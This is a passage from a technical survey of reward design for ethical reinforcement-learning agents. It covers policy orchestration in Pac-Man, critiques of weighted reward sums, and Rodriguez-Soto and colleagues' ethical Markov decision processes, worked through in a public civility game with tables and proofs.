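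A third component, the orchestrator, chose at each step which of the two policies made the next move. It learned from a weighted sum of the two rewards and the values expected later, with weight λ on the learned reward and 1 − λ on the game score. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ above 0.22, the orchestrator used the score-seeking policy until Pac-Man could eat ghosts, then switched to the ghost-sparing policy until the danger had passed.

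Noothigattu and colleagues combined two policies, rather than adding the two rewards together and training a single policy, so that an observer could see which one controlled the agent at any moment. The learned reward behind the ghost-sparing policy also favoured eating dots and winning, and penalised losing, because the demonstrators had been trying to win. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that we cannot really call the policy's actions morally right or wrong, since no reward in the system represents morality alone. Later researchers used the same game under the name "Vegan Pac-Man". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used it to test an agent guided by explicit norms, a design closer to later constraint-based ones.

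### What behaviour leaves out

Both ethics shaping and the Pac-Man study assumed that an agent can learn right and wrong by watching. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had already criticised that assumption in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), where they argued against relying on inverse reinforcement learning to guarantee ethical behaviour. They held that machines need to represent norms explicitly to coordinate and reason morally with people.

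As Wu and Lin report the argument, one problem is that the agent may pick up the biases of the people it observes. Another is that some norms extend over time. Suppose anyone who steps on the flower bed ought to tell the owner. Whether the delivery robot should confess at the door then depends on whether it stepped on the flower bed on the way. If the state records only the robot's position, the robot can learn that some visitors confess at the door and most do not, but it cannot learn when it should confess.

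Wu and Lin answered that their method does not need data from people who share the agent's goal, so the biases of one group matter less. This helps with the habits of shoppers, for example, but not with a prejudice that most people share. On the problem of time, they suggested keeping a running record of recent behaviour, so that penalties disappear when a norm goes out of use. This would not help the robot at the door, which needs to remember its own past.

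Even a complete history of an agent's behavior would leave its reasons uncertain. A Pac-Man that never eats ghosts may be obeying a prohibition or may dislike eating them. The difference matters if the reward for eating ghosts goes up, because a large enough reward would outweigh a dislike but not a strict prohibition.

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the agent considers only the actions that best satisfy the stated norms, then picks the one with the highest reward. This ordering is lexicographic, with norms first and the task second. It also requires someone to write the norms down, which Abel and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

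### The scale of the rewards

A separate objection was to combining the moral and task rewards in a weighted sum. In "Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem" (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argued that this makes an agent's behavior depend on the relative scale of its rewards, so a large enough gain on one objective can outweigh any loss on another.

For example, a larger reward for speed could send the delivery robot back across the flower bed. The Pac-Man agents were just as sensitive to λ, where a change of 0.005 separated an agent that ate many ghosts from one that ate almost none.

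Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues recommended keeping the objectives in a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, such as one that requires a minimum level of safety before the other objectives count. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later kept the weighted sum and answered the objection to it with a guarantee about the size of the weight.

### What the bonuses paid for

Several of these systems used both penalties and bonuses, but the sign of a reward did not distinguish duties from praiseworthy acts. Giving ethics a larger weight would not have solved this problem, because it lay in the moral signal itself.

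In ethics shaping, the comparison that penalises the delivery robot for crossing the flower bed also rewards it for keeping to the path, which people nearly always do and the robot does too rarely. The robot therefore gets a bonus for doing no more than its duty. A method that learns from what most people do will also tend to treat an unusually good deed as a deviation. Suppose that 2% of passers-by stop to set a fallen flowerpot upright, and that the robot has become inclined to do it more often. Ethics shaping penalises the robot for this, just as it would for trampling the flowers, because people hardly ever do it.

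Wu and Lin came closest to separating required acts from acts beyond duty in their Grab a Milk experiment. They wrote that it "would be better" if crying babies got help, and described this as something a robot must do voluntarily, which sounds like an act beyond duty. But they described the bonus in general as teaching machines what they should do but fail to do. The simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones with the same probability, so the data did not show which act was required and which was merely kind.

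The agent's total reward also did not separate helping from hurting. Suppose comforting a crying baby adds 5 to the reward and hurting a quiet one subtracts 5. Two routes are equally long, but one comforts two babies and hurts a third, while the other comforts one baby and hurts none. Both add 5 to the total, so the agent has no reason to prefer the route that hurts nobody.

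## Penalties for broken norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts: the 2020 model

An agent with a single moral reward can offset the penalty for hurting one baby with the reward for comforting two. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) divides the moral reward into a part that only penalises broken norms and a part that only rewards praiseworthy acts. Conduct counts as ethical only if it does as well as possible on each part separately. The model has several agents that interfere with one another, so it also raises the question of whether agents that each pursue their own reward will settle on ethical conduct.

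### From social dilemmas to moral ones

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. The classic versions reduce the choice to a single move, either cooperating or defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real cooperation takes place over time and is a property of a whole policy. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. Because a single shot doesn't make a player a defector, they measured aggressiveness by how often a player fired.

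The 2020 model is a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents. All the agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. The value of an agent's policy therefore depends on what the others do. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent more reward, given the others' current policies. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if every agent is playing a best response.

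Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues thought this framework lacked an ethical dimension. It evaluates agents by outcomes, although norms may also forbid particular actions. Its goal is the outcome that is best for the agents, but a society's moral values may call for a different one.

### Norms, praise and the three rewards

In the 2020 model, a norm is written ⟨c, θ(a), p⟩. It applies when the condition c holds, and the deontic operator θ then makes the action a obligatory, permitted or prohibited. The penalty p is a positive number that the agent loses if it breaks the norm.

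The first two parts come from *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, in which Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues studied how a central authority could create norms for a group of agents while watching them interact. One of their norms prohibits a car at a junction from going when another car is to its left and nothing is in front or to its right. Their norms carried no sanctions, so the 2020 paper added the penalty.

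Norms also serve moral values, such as civility. Several of the same researchers had already used values to decide which norms a society should adopt when it cannot adopt them all (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, 2018). In the 2020 model, a moral value consists of a set of norms and an action evaluation function, E. E gives each action, under each condition, a number that is positive if the action is praiseworthy, negative if it is blameworthy and zero if it is neutral. To be consistent with the norms, E must be negative for any action that a norm prohibits, and zero or positive for any action that a norm requires or expressly permits.

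The two moral rewards follow directly:

R_N(s, a) = −(the sum of the penalties for all norms that action a breaks in state s)

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(C(s), a))

Here C(s) is the description of state s in the language of the norms, such as "garbage in front, other agent nearby". The agent receives the sum R = R_0 + R_N + R_E. This model has no ethical weight yet, so the designer controls the strength of the moral rewards by choosing the penalties and the values of E.

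Suppose the delivery robot is subject to only one norm, which prohibits crossing the flower bed and carries a penalty of 4.

| Act | E | R_N | R_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the flower bed | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Keeping to the path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing a fallen flowerpot upright | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slamming the gate | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum replaces negative values of E with zero, so the agent never receives them. This prevents the robot from being penalised twice for crossing the bed. It also means that the robot receives no penalty for slamming the gate, one of Chisholm's offences, even though the evaluation function gives it a negative value.

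The division also allows an agent to be rewarded for doing its duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe required acts as the minimum expected of everybody, without the praiseworthiness of recommended ones, but their consistency rule allows E to be positive for an obligatory act. The agent would then lose p for neglecting the duty and gain E for doing it. The evaluative reward is therefore limited to acts beyond duty only if the designer chooses the values of E that way.

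### Compliant, praiseworthy and ethically aligned policies

Since the reward is a sum, the value of a policy also divides into three parts, V_0, V_N and V_E. The model uses the last two to define three kinds of policy:

- **Norm-compliant:** V_N = 0 from every state, so the agent never breaks a norm.
- **Praiseworthy:** V_E is as high as any policy could make it from every state, given what the other agents do.
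- **Ethically aligned:** the policy is both norm-compliant and praiseworthy.

An ethically aligned robot must be both norm-compliant and praiseworthy. A robot that never leaves the gate complies with the norms, but it isn't praiseworthy if there is a flowerpot it could set upright. A robot that tramples the bed on its way to the pot isn't ethically aligned either, even if it is praiseworthy. The definition never adds V_N to V_E, so extra praise cannot compensate for a broken norm.

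The agent, however, learns from the sum, so the designer has to choose numbers that make the highest total coincide with the definition.

Sometimes no policy is ethically aligned. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the trivial example of a game with one state, where the only available action breaks a norm. They therefore restrict their solution to games in which all the agents can be ethically aligned at once. This restriction is an early form of the existence condition.

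A game of this kind is a sequential moral dilemma if it also has at least one Nash equilibrium that is not ethically aligned. The agents could all behave ethically, but they may not if each pursues its own reward.

### The public civility game

The example is a small grid on which two agents, Left and Right, walk to their destinations every day. A piece of garbage lies on one of six squares, chosen at random, and may block one agent's way. At each time step, an agent can move forward, left or right. If the garbage is directly in front, the agent can instead push it in one of those directions. The garbage may end up on the agents' route, on a side square where it blocks nobody, or in a wastebasket. If it lands on an agent, that agent gets hurt.

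The individual reward is 20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other tick, with 3 subtracted whenever the garbage is on the walker's square. An episode lasts at most 20 ticks. The moral value is civility. Its one norm prohibits throwing garbage at a nearby agent, and its one praiseworthy act is putting garbage in a wastebasket.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe three ways to deal with garbage that blocks the path:

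- **Unethical:** push it away at once to reach the destination as fast as possible, even if it hits the other walker.
- **Regimented:** wait until the other walker is out of range, then push it aside.
- **Ethical:** push it all the way to the nearest wastebasket.

Delay sharply reduces a trip's value because the discount factor is only 0.7. Under the reward rules, an unobstructed trip of three ticks is worth −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1, and a fourth tick reduces this to 4.67. The table below gives the individual values, Left's first, when each walker follows either the unethical or the ethical policy, averaged over the garbage's starting positions.

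| | Right acts ethically | Right acts unethically |
|---|---|---|
| Left acts ethically | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left acts unethically | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

If Right acts ethically, Left gets 6.38 for acting unethically and 5.30 for acting ethically. If Right acts unethically, Left gets 5.45 for acting unethically and 4.37 for acting ethically. Left therefore gets 1.08 more by acting unethically in both cases, and the same is true for Right. The only equilibrium is for both to act unethically.

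In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which this resembles, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The walkers instead get 5.45 each when both are unethical and only 5.30 each when both are ethical. The game therefore fails two conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma. They require mutual cooperation to be better than mutual defection, and also better than taking equal turns at exploiting and being exploited. Over two rounds, mutual cooperation gives each walker 10.60, while taking turns gives 6.38 plus 4.37, or 10.75. By these figures, the public civility game is a moral dilemma but not a social one. The walkers have no shared interest in becoming civil, so the case for civility has to come from the moral value.

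### Choosing the penalty and the payment

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues solve the dilemma by changing the rewards, which they call a structural solution because it changes the rules of the game. Every Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium. If the new rewards ensure that an unethical policy is never a best response, every equilibrium must be ethically aligned.

They propose a stricter test that checks this with a single comparison. An agent's best ethical policy, facing the worst possible behaviour by the others, must earn more than any unethical policy earns under the best possible behaviour by the others. In the table, that means raising the 4.37 of an ethical walker with an unethical partner above the 6.38 of an unethical walker with an ethical partner. They set both the penalty for throwing garbage at someone and the reward for using the wastebasket to 10, and note that infinitely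 many other settings would work. The 10 only has to be large enough to change what the walkers do, so it does not measure how wrong it is to throw garbage at people.

They also concluded that suitable numbers can solve any sequential moral dilemma, which is too strong because their definition of a policy allows random choices. For example, a walker with a considerate partner might use the wastebasket in all but one run in a million. This policy is unethical by definition, but it earns almost exactly as much as a perfectly ethical policy with the same partner. It can therefore earn more than a perfectly ethical policy with a hostile partner, so the strict test fails however large the numbers are. The basic condition avoids this problem because it compares policies while the others behave the same way, but checking it takes far more than one comparison.

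The paper doesn't give a procedure for finding the numbers either. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) describes the 2020 environment as hand-crafted and presents it as a first demonstration that such an environment was possible.

Handling several agents turned out to be harder than the 2020 conclusion suggests. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) still called it an open problem to guarantee that all agents in a system learn to behave ethically, and offered a guarantee for a particular family of games. According to *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), that guarantee assumes that every agent can see the whole environment and has a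 best way to behave whatever the others do.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues gave up the guarantee to train five agents with deep learning on a much larger map. Their agents gather apples and share a donation box. A single ethical reward again combines bonuses and penalties. It adds 0.7 when an agent that has enough to survive donates an apple, and subtracts 1 when an agent takes one without justification.

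### What each reward added

The 2020 experiment compared three versions of the civility game: one with only the individual reward, one that added the normative reward, and one that added both moral rewards. In each version, both walkers used Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.5 and some random exploration. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ran each version 300 times, with 3,000 episodes of training and 1,000 of testing per run.

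| Rewards | Someone gets hurt | Garbage in wastebasket | Garbage on a side square | Ticks per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 63% | 13% | 13% | 3.68 |
| Individual and normative | 0% | 45% | 45% | 4.05 |
| All three | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.08 |

The normative reward eliminated the violence. It also more than tripled how often walkers used the wastebasket, even though it did not reward them for that. They could no longer throw garbage at each other, so they had to put it somewhere else, and they used the wastebasket and the side squares equally often. After the evaluative reward was added, they put all of it in the wastebasket.

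The norm added 0.37 ticks of travel time, while the evaluative reward added only 0.03, well within the reported margin of 0.1. This makes the game an easy test of praiseworthy conduct, because once the walkers were obeying the norm, the good deed took them hardly any longer than the neutral alternative. The acts that interested Urmson involved sacrifice.

The heavy discounting seems to be why civility does worse in the payoff table. Walkers with all three rewards took 0.4 ticks longer than those with only the individual reward, and so lost 0.4 points. But with only the individual reward, a walker lost at least 3 points in 63% of episodes, an average of at least 0.9 points per walker. Without discounting, each walker would have been about half a point better off when both were civil.

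The walkers were not guaranteed to learn these policies. Q-learning converges in a fixed MDP, but as Leibo and colleagues point out, two agents that learn at the same time each face an environment that keeps changing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues relied on the learning curves instead. They calculated that, with all three rewards, ideal play would earn 25 points for a walker who has to deal with the garbage (20 + 10, minus three moves and an average of two pushes) and 17 for one with a clear path. The average is 21, which is where the curve levelled off. With only the individual reward, the corresponding figure was about 15, but most of the difference comes from the reward for using the wastebasket.

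The experiment shows the effect of adding the evaluative reward to the penalty, but it had no run with the evaluative reward alone, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributes. A calculation from the game's rewards suggests that the penalty may have been unnecessary. Suppose a walker faces the garbage with three moves still to make, and that one push would throw it at the other walker while two would put it in the wastebasket. Throwing it at the other walker is worth 4.67. Using the wastebasket delays arrival by one tick, which lowers the individual value to 2.27, but the evaluative reward adds 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 9.27, so the walker would choose the wastebasket even without a penalty.

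The walkers also cannot earn more praise by breaking the norm, because the game has only one piece of garbage and throwing it at someone does not help get it into the wastebasket. A single moral reward of 10 for putting the garbage in the wastebasket and −10 for hitting someone would have produced the same total at every step. The experiment therefore cannot show whether separating the two rewards prevents the kind of trade that was possible with the babies.

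## The ethical Markov decision process of 2021 and its guarantee

The two 10s in the civility game were set by hand, and there was no method for finding suitable numbers in other environments. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues supplied one. They returned to a single learning agent and proved that, if an ethical policy exists, a large enough weight on the moral rewards makes every optimal policy ethical.

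The 2021 paper splits the designer's work into two steps. Reward specification turns moral knowledge into rewards, and ethical embedding combines those rewards with the agent's own. The paper deals only with the embedding and takes the moral rewards as given. It responds to the objection about the relative scale of the rewards, which matters most when no gain in the agent's own reward can justify a moral violation. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it.

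The method changes the agent's rewards but not its learning algorithm. In his thesis, Rodríguez Soto compares this to mechanism design, the study of incentives that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. The designer may not control how the agent learns, particularly if someone else built it. If the rewards are set correctly, an agent that only tries to maximize its total reward will behave ethically, even with an algorithm as basic as Q-learning.

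### Three definitions

An ethical MDP consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T and three rewards:

M = ⟨S, A, (R_0, R_N, R_E), T⟩

The normative reward R_N(s, a) is zero or negative for every state and action, and the evaluative reward R_E(s, a) is zero or positive. The individual reward R_0 can have either sign. Formally, the two moral rewards differ only in sign. A penalty for wearing green would satisfy the definition of a normative reward, so the moral content has to come from whoever specifies the rewards.

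A policy π is ethical if it reaches two maxima at once:

V_N(π) = max V_N(ρ) and V_E(π) = max V_E(ρ)

where each maximum runs over all policies ρ, and the equalities hold from every state. In plain words, no other policy incurs a smaller total penalty and no other policy earns more praise.

The 2020 definition required V_N = 0. The two definitions agree whenever the agent can obey every norm. If every available policy breaks some norm, none is ethical under the older definition, but the policy with the smallest penalty can still be ethical under the newer one.

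An ethical-optimal policy is the best of the ethical policies for the agent's own task:

V_0(π) = max V_0(ρ), where ρ ranges only over ethical policies

Suppose a fallen flowerpot lies one step along the delivery robot's path. Standing it upright takes one step and earns an evaluative reward of 2. The other rewards are as before, and γ is still 0.9.

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Ethical? | Ethical-optimal? |
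|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the bed | 8 | −3.6 | 0 | No | No |
| Keep to the path and ignore the pot | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Keep to the path, right the pot, deliver | 4.58 | 0 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Right the pot, then stand still forever | −10 | 0 | 1.8 | Yes | No |

The last robot never delivers the parcel, but it counts as ethical because it breaks no norm and earns all the available praise. A robot that meets the third definition also delivers the parcel. There can be several ethical-optimal policies, but they all have the same three values.

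### The existence condition

A finite MDP has an optimal policy for any single reward, so some policy maximizes V_N and some policy maximizes V_E, but there may be no policy that maximizes both. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore assume that at least one ethical policy exists. They link this assumption to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do.

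The condition is stronger than the principle because it covers praiseworthy acts, which may not be duties, and requires the agent to be able to do everything together. If the flowerpot lay in the middle of the flower bed, the robot could keep off the bed or right the pot, but not both, so the theorem below would not apply.

In principle, a designer can check the condition one state at a time. In each state, some actions keep the total penalty as small as possible, and some keep the most praise achievable. An ethical policy exists exactly when, in every state, at least one action does both.

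### The theorem and its proof

The designer combines the three rewards into one:

R = R_0 + w_N R_N + w_E R_E

The weight on the individual reward stays at 1. The ethical embedding problem is to find positive weights w_N and w_E for which every optimal policy under the combined reward is ethical-optimal. The condition covers every optimal policy because the agent might learn any of them.

The theorem guarantees that a solution exists if the existence condition holds, and that the two moral weights can be equal. That is, for some ethical weight w > 0, every optimal policy under R_0 + w(R_N + R_E) is ethical-optimal. The fuller proof is in a workshop paper of the same year by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The proof works by raising the weight until every unethical policy has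 a lower value than an ethical one.

1. Take any deterministic policy ρ that is not ethical. By the existence condition, there is also an ethical policy π. From every state, π does at least as well as ρ on V_N and at least as well on V_E. From some state it does strictly better on at least one of them, or ρ would be ethical too. From that state, the sum V_N + V_E is therefore lower for ρ than for π. Call the difference g.
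2. From the same state, ρ may have a higher individual value. Call its advantage d. The combined score of π is then higher than that of ρ by wg − d, which is positive once w is greater than d/g. An optimal policy has to be best from every state, so ρ is not optimal at that weight or at any higher one.
3. Every unethical deterministic policy has a threshold of this kind. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of the thresholds is the highest. Choose w above it, and no unethical deterministic policy is optimal.
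4. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so it must be an ethical one. All ethical policies have the same V_N and the same V_E. Only V_0 can separate them, and the winner is ethical-optimal.

Step 1 depends on the existence condition. If no policy were best on both moral values, ρ could be worse than its rival on one and better on the other, and either policy could have the higher sum.

Step 3 depends on the finite number of policies. Suppose the robot could clip the corner of the flower bed by any distance x, saving time worth √x and incurring a penalty of x. Clipping it by 0.01 would gain 0.1 and lose 0.01, so the weight would have to exceed 10 to prevent it. Clipping it by 0.0001 would gain 0.01 and lose 0.0001, so the weight would have to exceed 100. No finite weight would prevent every trespass, because the gain from a small enough one would still exceed its weighted penalty.

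There are also infinitely many policies that involve chance, and very rare lapses were enough to make the strict test of 2020 fail. Such lapses don't undermine the 2021 guarantee. If an agent follows π except in one run in a million, when it follows ρ, its advantage in individual value shrinks to a millionth of d, but its moral shortfall also shrinks to a millionth of g. The threshold weight is therefore still d/g.

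### Why one moral weight is enough

An ethical policy has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E. It therefore has the highest value of w_N V_N + w_E V_E for any positive weights, and every unethical policy has a lower value from at least one state. Once both weights are large enough, their ratio doesn't affect which policy ranks highest, so the designer can set them equal and only has to find one number.

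How serious a broken norm is relative to a missed good deed depends on the numbers in R_N and R_E. Multiplying both rewards by the same weight w leaves their ratio unchanged, so equal weights do not make a broken norm and a missed good deed equally serious.

If the existence condition holds, the ethical policies are exactly those with the highest sum V_N + V_E. Merging the two moral rewards from the start would therefore give the same ethical and ethical-optimal policies. The workshop paper does merge them, with R_N + R_E as one component of the reward. The separate maxima are still needed to state the existence condition, which rules out a best policy that makes up for broken norms with praise.

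### The civility game by hand

The worked example is a version of the public civility game with one learner. Garbage blocks the left walker's way, and the right walker has a fixed behaviour. The rewards and the discount factor of 0.7 are the same as in 2020, except that the walker no longer loses points when the garbage is on its own square. Three policies come out on top at one ethical weight or another:

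| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 or more |

The individual values correspond to trips of four, five and six steps. The unethical policy, for example, takes four steps and has an individual value of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Its penalty of 10 is not discounted because it comes at the first step. The evaluative value of 2.4 is 10 × 0.7⁴, so the garbage goes in the wastebasket at the fifth step.

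With ethical weight w, the combined scores are:

- Unethical: 4.67 − 10w
- Regimented: 2.27
- Ethical: 0.59 + 2.4w

The regimented policy begins to outscore the unethical one at w = 0.24, where 4.67 − 10w = 2.27. The ethical policy begins to outscore the regimented one at w = 0.7, where 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27. The ethical policy begins to outscore the unethical one at a weight of about 0.33, but both score about 1.4 there, well below the regimented policy's 2.27.

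| Ethical weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.7 | −2.33 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1 | −5.33 | 2.27 | 2.99 |

A weight of 0.5 is enough to stop the walker throwing garbage at anyone, but not enough to make it use the wastebasket. A weight of exactly 0.7 produces a tie, so the weight has to be higher than that. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest 0.71. Adding the three rewards, as in 2020, is the same as using a weight of 1, which is higher than necessary for this version of the game.

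In the workshop paper, the right walker waits at its first step half the time. The middle policy has an individual value of 1.43 and a moral value of 1.2, halfway between the regimented and ethical policies in the table above. The first switch moves to 0.52, but the second stays at (1.43 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7 because the middle policy's individual advantage over the ethical policy and its moral shortfall are both halved. The same happened for the agent with rare lapses.

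The algorithm automates the calculation. It first uses a restricted form of Convex Hull Value Iteration to find the policies that score highest at some ethical weight. It then picks the one with the highest V_N + V_E and returns a weight just above the point where this policy starts to score higher than the others.

That weight is valid only for the rewards used to calculate it. If the reward for arriving were 40 instead of 20, the regimented policy would be worth 7.07 on the walker's own task and the ethical policy 3.95, so the ethical weight would have to exceed 1.3. A weight of 0.71 would then produce a regimented walker. The behaviour is as sensitive to the scale of the rewards as the critics of weighted sums said, but the designer can now calculate the right weight instead of guessing.

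The penalty is unnecessary in this example, as it was in the 2020 experiment. Without the normative reward, an evaluative weight above 1.7 would still rank the ethical policy first, since 0.59 + 2.4 × 1.7 = 4.67.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns policies that are exactly optimal for the rewards the designer supplied. If the designer forgot to prohibit leaving garbage in someone else's way, an ethical-optimal agent may do it.

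The theorem also doesn't cover conduct during training. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the left walker with Q-learning at a weight of 0.71, and within 1,500 episodes its values had settled at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for the moral rewards, exactly matching the ethical policy. But Q-learning has to keep trying every action, including throwing garbage at the other walker. The guarantee therefore depends on some bad behaviour during training, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a street.

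The guarantee also depends on the agent having found the optimal policy in training. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the agent as certain to be ethical-optimal once its policy approximates the optimal one well enough. For deterministic policies in a finite environment, "well enough" means that the policy's score is closer to the best score than the second-best policy's score is. In the civility game at a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy scores about 2.29 and the regimented one 2.27, a gap of roughly 1%, so a learner that came within 2% of the best score might never use the wastebasket.

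A policy that involves chance can come just as close to the optimum while sometimes breaking a norm. If the walker used the wastebasket in 199 runs out of 200 and threw the garbage at the other walker in the remaining one, its score would fall by almost the same 0.024. Below the optimum, the agent can again make up for broken norms with praise, because its single reward does not distinguish them. A higher weight widens the gap between the ethical and regimented policies but doesn't prevent this trade-off. At very high weights, never using the wastebasket lowers the score about as much as throwing garbage at someone in one run out of five.

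Larger environments need deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Rodríguez Soto accepts that the guarantee does not hold there, since no deep learning algorithm is certain to converge to an optimal policy. Even if a designer computed the correct weight by brute force, the agent might not learn the policy that the weight makes optimal. He argues for establishing the theory for the tabular case first.

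Recent experiments give some idea of the shortfall. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained deep agents to play Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated levels. In one of their tests, which has no evaluative reward, an agent loses 10 points for killing a harmless creature such as a cow, and it can grow plants for food instead.

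| Weight on the penalty | Average game score | Episodes with at least one kill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% |
| 1 | 31.8 | 1% |

The killing at a weight of 0.1 does not contradict the theorem. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5 points in the game, so a weighted penalty of 1 is too small to deter it. The remaining 1% may be due to imperfect learning, since a penalty of 10 outweighs the usual gain, but a kill might also be worth more than 10 points to an agent about to starve. Nobody knows the optimal policy for a game of this size, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

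Singh and colleagues are more concerned with averages. A value is an average over runs, and good conduct in one run does not undo harm in another. Among the agents trained with a weight of 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 2.2 kills. An exactly ethical policy avoids this problem if full compliance is possible. Its V_N is then zero, and because the normative reward is never positive, this means that penalties occur with probability zero. With an imperfect learner, the same small average penalty can come from a minor lapse in many runs or a serious one in a few.

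## Deriving the two rewards from a moral value, 2022

The 2021 paper took the two moral rewards as given, with no method for getting from an idea such as civility to the numbers in R_N and R_E. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced a method that turns a description of a moral value into the two rewards, and they proved that the rewards match the description.

They follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating the question of which moral theory a machine should follow from the question of how to encode it. Their paper deals only with the second, so the designer still has to decide what to forbid and what to praise. They wanted a format that would work for duty ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics. Their format suits duty ethics best, because it consists of norms and ratings for actions. A consequentialist can use it by rating each action according to its likely effects.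 It suits virtue ethics less well, since it leaves out the agent's character and motives.

### Norms and an evaluation

As in 2020, a moral value consists of a set of norms, N, and an evaluation function, E. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges one action. E now gives each action a number from −1, for actions that strongly demote the moral value, to 1, for actions that strongly promote it. The consistency rule still requires E to be negative for any action a norm prohibits, and zero or positive for any action a norm obliges. In the civility game, E is −1 for hitting the other walker with garbage, which the game's one norm prohibits, and 1 for putting the garbage in the wastebasket.

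The 2020 norms also included a condition, such as "garbage in front, other agent nearby". In 2022, the situation became part of the action's definition. For example, "hit" means running into garbage and then throwing it at a nearby walker, which the agent can do only in some states. The model therefore needs two separate actions for an act that is harmless in one situation and wrong in another.

The consistency rule prevents one norm from obliging an action that another prohibits, because E cannot be both negative and non-negative. But two norms could still oblige different actions at the same moment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that a moral value contains no such conflicts. They justify this with the AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

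### The formulas

Each norm n has a penalty function, which depends on the state s and the action a that the agent takes there:

P_n(s, a) = −1 if n prohibits a, or if n obliges a different action that is available in s

P_n(s, a) = 0 otherwise

R_N again adds up the penalties for all the norms, and R_E again replaces negative ratings with zero. Their sum is the full moral reward, R_v:

R_v(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a) = Σ P_n(s, a) + max(0, E(a))

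The table applies these formulas to four actions in the civility game. The first two ratings come from the 2022 paper. The third follows from Rodríguez Soto's description of gently pushing the garbage aside as neutral. The fourth is hypothetical and represents a designer who disapproves of leaving garbage in the other walker's way but does not prohibit it.

| Action | E | R_N | R_E | R_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
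| Throwing the garbage at the other walker | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Putting it in the wastebasket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushing it gently aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving it in the other walker's way | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Obligations need more care than prohibitions, because the agent is penalized at every step where it could do its duty but does something else. Suppose the delivery robot must close the gate and ring the bell, and can do either as soon as it arrives. If it does one and then the other, the formula subtracts 1 at the first step for the duty that had to wait, even though most people would say the robot had done both duties. The designer can avoid this by making the bell available only after the gate is shut.

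In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each norm its own penalty, so hitting someone could carry a larger penalty than walking on the grass. Under the 2022 formula, the penalty is 1 for each, so R_N counts broken norms. This fits Berker's view that no act is more forbidden than another. The designer can still record that hitting someone is much worse by rating it −1 and walking on the grass −0.1, but R_E replaces both ratings with zero, so the agent never receives this information. This doesn't matter if the agent learns an ethical policy, because it then breaks neither norm. If it doesn't learn one, it gets the same moral reward for hitting someone as for walking on the grass.

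### Bad but permitted acts

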